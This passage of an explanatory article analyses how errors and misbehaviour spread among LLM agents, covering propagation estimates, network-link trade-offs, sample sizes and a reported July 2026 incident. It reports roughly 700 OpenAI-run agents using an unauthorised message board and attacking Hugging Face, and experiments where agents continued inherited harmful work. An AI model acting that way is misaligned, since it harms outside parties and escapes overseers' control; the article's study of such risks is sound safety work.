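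Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three versions of the Qwen language model and six ways of organising the agents, using questions held out from the fitting. They compared the predicted and actual strength of propagation across experimental conditions, such as where the error entered. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the conditions in the same order, was between 0.83 and 0.85. A regression that ignored the intermediate steps scored between 0.36 and 0.58.

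REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 and the rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.93.

These are predictions for new questions, but only on systems the researchers had already measured. Yu and colleagues estimate the effects separately for each model and workflow, so a new combination needs new measurements.

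### How many links a group can afford

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) examines how many links a group of agents should have. More links let agents check one another's answers but also give errors more ways to spread.

They model checking as a majority vote. If each agent is right 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an agent needs 16 neighbours for the majority to be right 90 per cent of the time. For spreading, the reproduction number R is the number of neighbours multiplied by τ. With 16 neighbours, R stays below 1 only if τ is below 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If τ is 4 per cent, any number of neighbours from 16 to 24 meets both conditions, but if τ is 8 per cent, no number does.

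This trade-off depends on how much agents communicate. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra links weaken the existing ones, as they do for Gai and Kapadia's banks, but for agents R stays the same.

Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 cascades among 32 agents, and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents passed on the error:

| Neighbours per agent | τ | R | Chance of an outbreak |
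|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 0.64 | 5% |
| 30 | 4% | 1.20 | 20% |
| 16 | 8% | 1.28 | 27% |
| 30 | 8% | 2.40 | 58% |

The risk rises gradually as R passes 1, so a group this small has no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe. Even an exact value of R leaves some uncertainty about the risk. When the agents divided a fixed amount of communication and R was 1.2 in every network, the chance of an outbreak ranged from 16 to 28 per cent, depending on the number of neighbours.

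The researchers also ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. They told each agent how reliable its own source was (between 74 and 90 per cent) and set the reliability of a neighbour's false report at 80 per cent. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 immediate neighbours accepted the false claim when agents had two, four and five neighbours, respectively.

The experiment's design largely guaranteed that the prediction would match the results. The agents followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so each accepted the false report only when its own source was rated at 74 or 78 per cent. Two of the six agents had such sources, which fixes τ at one third, and the three averages are a third of 2, 4 and 5. Niu and colleagues say the experiment tests instruction-following and does not estimate how readily agents spread errors on their own.

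The experiment illustrates a weakness of R. With five neighbours, the first agent passed the claim to 1.67 others on average, which suggests a growing cascade. But in all 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the claim spread no further, because the remaining agents had better sources. An average τ doesn't reflect such differences between agents.

### How many trials a usable estimate takes

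The number of independent trials needed to estimate τ to within a given margin, with 95 per cent confidence, is

trials = 1.96² × τ (1 − τ) / margin²

If τ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.02, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or about 1,540 trials. A margin of 0.01 takes four times as many. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of measurements per agent from 5 to 100, the range of REPA's estimates shrank to about a fifth of its original width, as the formula implies.

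The precision needed depends on R. One failure causes R further failures on average, these cause R² more, and so on, so the average cascade, including the first failure, contains

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

failures if R is below 1. An R of 0.80 ± 0.05 gives an average of 4 to 6.7 failures. The same margin around 0.95 gives anything from 10 failures to a cascade without limit, or in practice one limited only by the number of agents. Estimates of R are therefore least useful when the system is close to the threshold, where an operator most needs them.

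The table assumes that τ is 0.2 and that four agents depend on each agent, so R is 0.8 and the true average is five failures:

| Independent trials | Margin for τ | Range for R | Range for average cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.18 | 0.10 to 1.50 | 1.1 to unlimited |
| 100 | ±0.08 | 0.49 to 1.11 | 1.9 to unlimited |
| 500 | ±0.035 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 2.9 to 17 |
| 1,540 | ±0.02 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 3.6 to 8.3 |
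| 3,930 | ±0.0125 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4.0 to 6.7 |

Recording whole cascades still takes a lot of data. If the number of new failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, estimating R to within 0.05 takes about 250 complete cascades, which would contain about 1,250 failures and 5,000 occasions on which a failure could spread to a dependent agent.

Running a few thousand trials is practical for short tasks. The 420 decisions in the grok-4.3 experiment used about 427,000 tokens, the units of text that language models process. At that rate, 1,540 trials would use about 1.6 million tokens. Long tasks use far more tokens per trial.

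Trials on the same task are usually not independent, which can make an estimate less precise than the formula suggests. If researchers run each task ten times and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, they need 3.7 times as many trials for the same precision, or about 5,700 instead of 1,540.

Errors in judging the results are harder to fix, because more trials do not reduce them. Suppose a language model decides whether each agent has failed, and it misses 10 per cent of failures and wrongly reports a failure in 5 per cent of the other cases. A true τ of 0.20 will then appear as 0.22 on average. Real judges may do worse. The judge that Yu and colleagues chose had an agreement score with stronger models of 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for invented content, where 1 is perfect agreement.

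### The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved real systems, so it is a rare recorded event to compare with cascade models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an August investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, who counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

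A simple epidemic formula converts these counts into a value of R:

share that joined = 1 − e^(−R × share that joined)

The formula assumes that one agent started the attack and that every agent was equally likely to influence every other. Under these assumptions, the share that joined (700 of 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent) gives an R of about 1.5, similar to that of a moderately contagious disease.

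The same counts could arise with little or no contagion. Agents that run on the same model and receive similar tasks may make the same choice independently. Wu and colleagues mention common inputs and independent discovery as possible reasons why so many agents ended up on the same message board. If some of the 700 joined the attack for such a shared reason and the rest followed them, the formula gives a lower R:

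| Agents that joined for a shared reason | Implied R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.35 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.6 |
| 700 | 0 |

The counts alone therefore cannot show whether R was above 1. The estimate of R also depends on which agents one includes. The 1,200 agents had all found the board already. If another 800 could have joined but never found it, the share falls to 35 per cent and R to 1.2, even with a single starting agent.

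Experiments suggest that a shared cause should be taken seriously. When Yu and colleagues gave every agent the same false information, the accuracy of the final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they gave it to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The simulations of Austrian banks showed a similar pattern.

Smaller incidents would help separate the explanations by providing evidence that one large event cannot. If R were 1.5 and each attack began with one agent, about 42 per cent of attacks would die out after reaching only a few agents. A record of many attacks that died out early would support contagion, as would logs showing that agents joined only after reading messages from agents that had already joined.

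Wu and colleagues describe misbehaviour among agents as an epidemic in which an agent occasionally starts misbehaving by accident, other agents copy it, and some agents correct themselves. They tested the copying part on 20 scenarios with four model set-ups. Agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks. When they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work and were told to continue, they did so in 40 to 95 per cent of cases.

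The contrast is large enough to hold up despite the small sample, but a result of 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. The researchers also wrote the harmful work with a modified model and inserted it themselves, so they measured only how readily agents continue harmful work of that kind. They acknowledge that their results do not demonstrate a cascade that spreads by itself, and they did not use the results to predict another system or fit them to the July counts.

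### When the model changes

Even a precise estimate of τ may apply only until the next update. Replacing the model behind a group of agents may change τ for all of them at once, which would make earlier trials a poor guide to the new version. Changing the agents' instructions or framework can have a similar effect, since τ differed twofold between two frameworks with the same pattern.

Small changes in τ matter when R is close to 1. If each agent has four dependants and an update raises τ from 0.20 to 0.25, R rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the average cascade grows from five failures to a size limited only by the number of agents. Detecting the change in τ with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 1,090 independent trials on each version. With 500 trials on each, an operator would miss it about half the time.

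Unlike bank supervisors, operators can at least repeat the measurements. They could rerun a calibration before each update goes live, as they would a software test. The results would apply only to the kinds of errors someone thought to plant, and only if the test group of agents resembles the one in use.

### Which outputs are within reach

The experiments already give usable accounts of mechanisms, such as agents continuing harmful work they would rarely start. They can also show the direction of an effect within one system. For example, the message-screening software that Xie and colleagues tested reduced the spread of a false claim in both groups for which they refitted τ.

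Operators can rank conditions and entry points in a system they have measured. REPA ordered conditions well, and its measurements identified the agent at fault 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for picking the agent with the largest change. Xie and colleagues found differences between entry points that are too large for sampling error to explain. In one star framework, a false claim planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an outer agent reached about 10 per cent. Nobody has shown that such rankings carry over to a different model or framework.

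An upper bound on τ is practical when τ is small. If an operator exposes agents to an error 300 times and none adopts it, τ is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With ten dependants per agent, R is below about 0.1, and the average cascade contains at most about 1.1 failures. Such a bound takes little testing and could justify connecting agents more closely. But it covers only the errors tested, and a change of wording can turn an error that rarely spreads into one that nearly always does.

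A loss forecast is much further away. It would require the frequency of initial failures and the cost of each one, as well as τ. Wu and colleagues ran too few normal tasks to measure how often agents start to misbehave, since an observed rate of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. It would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure to show that fewer than one task in 100,000 starts one, and the count would have to restart whenever an update changed the agents' behaviour.
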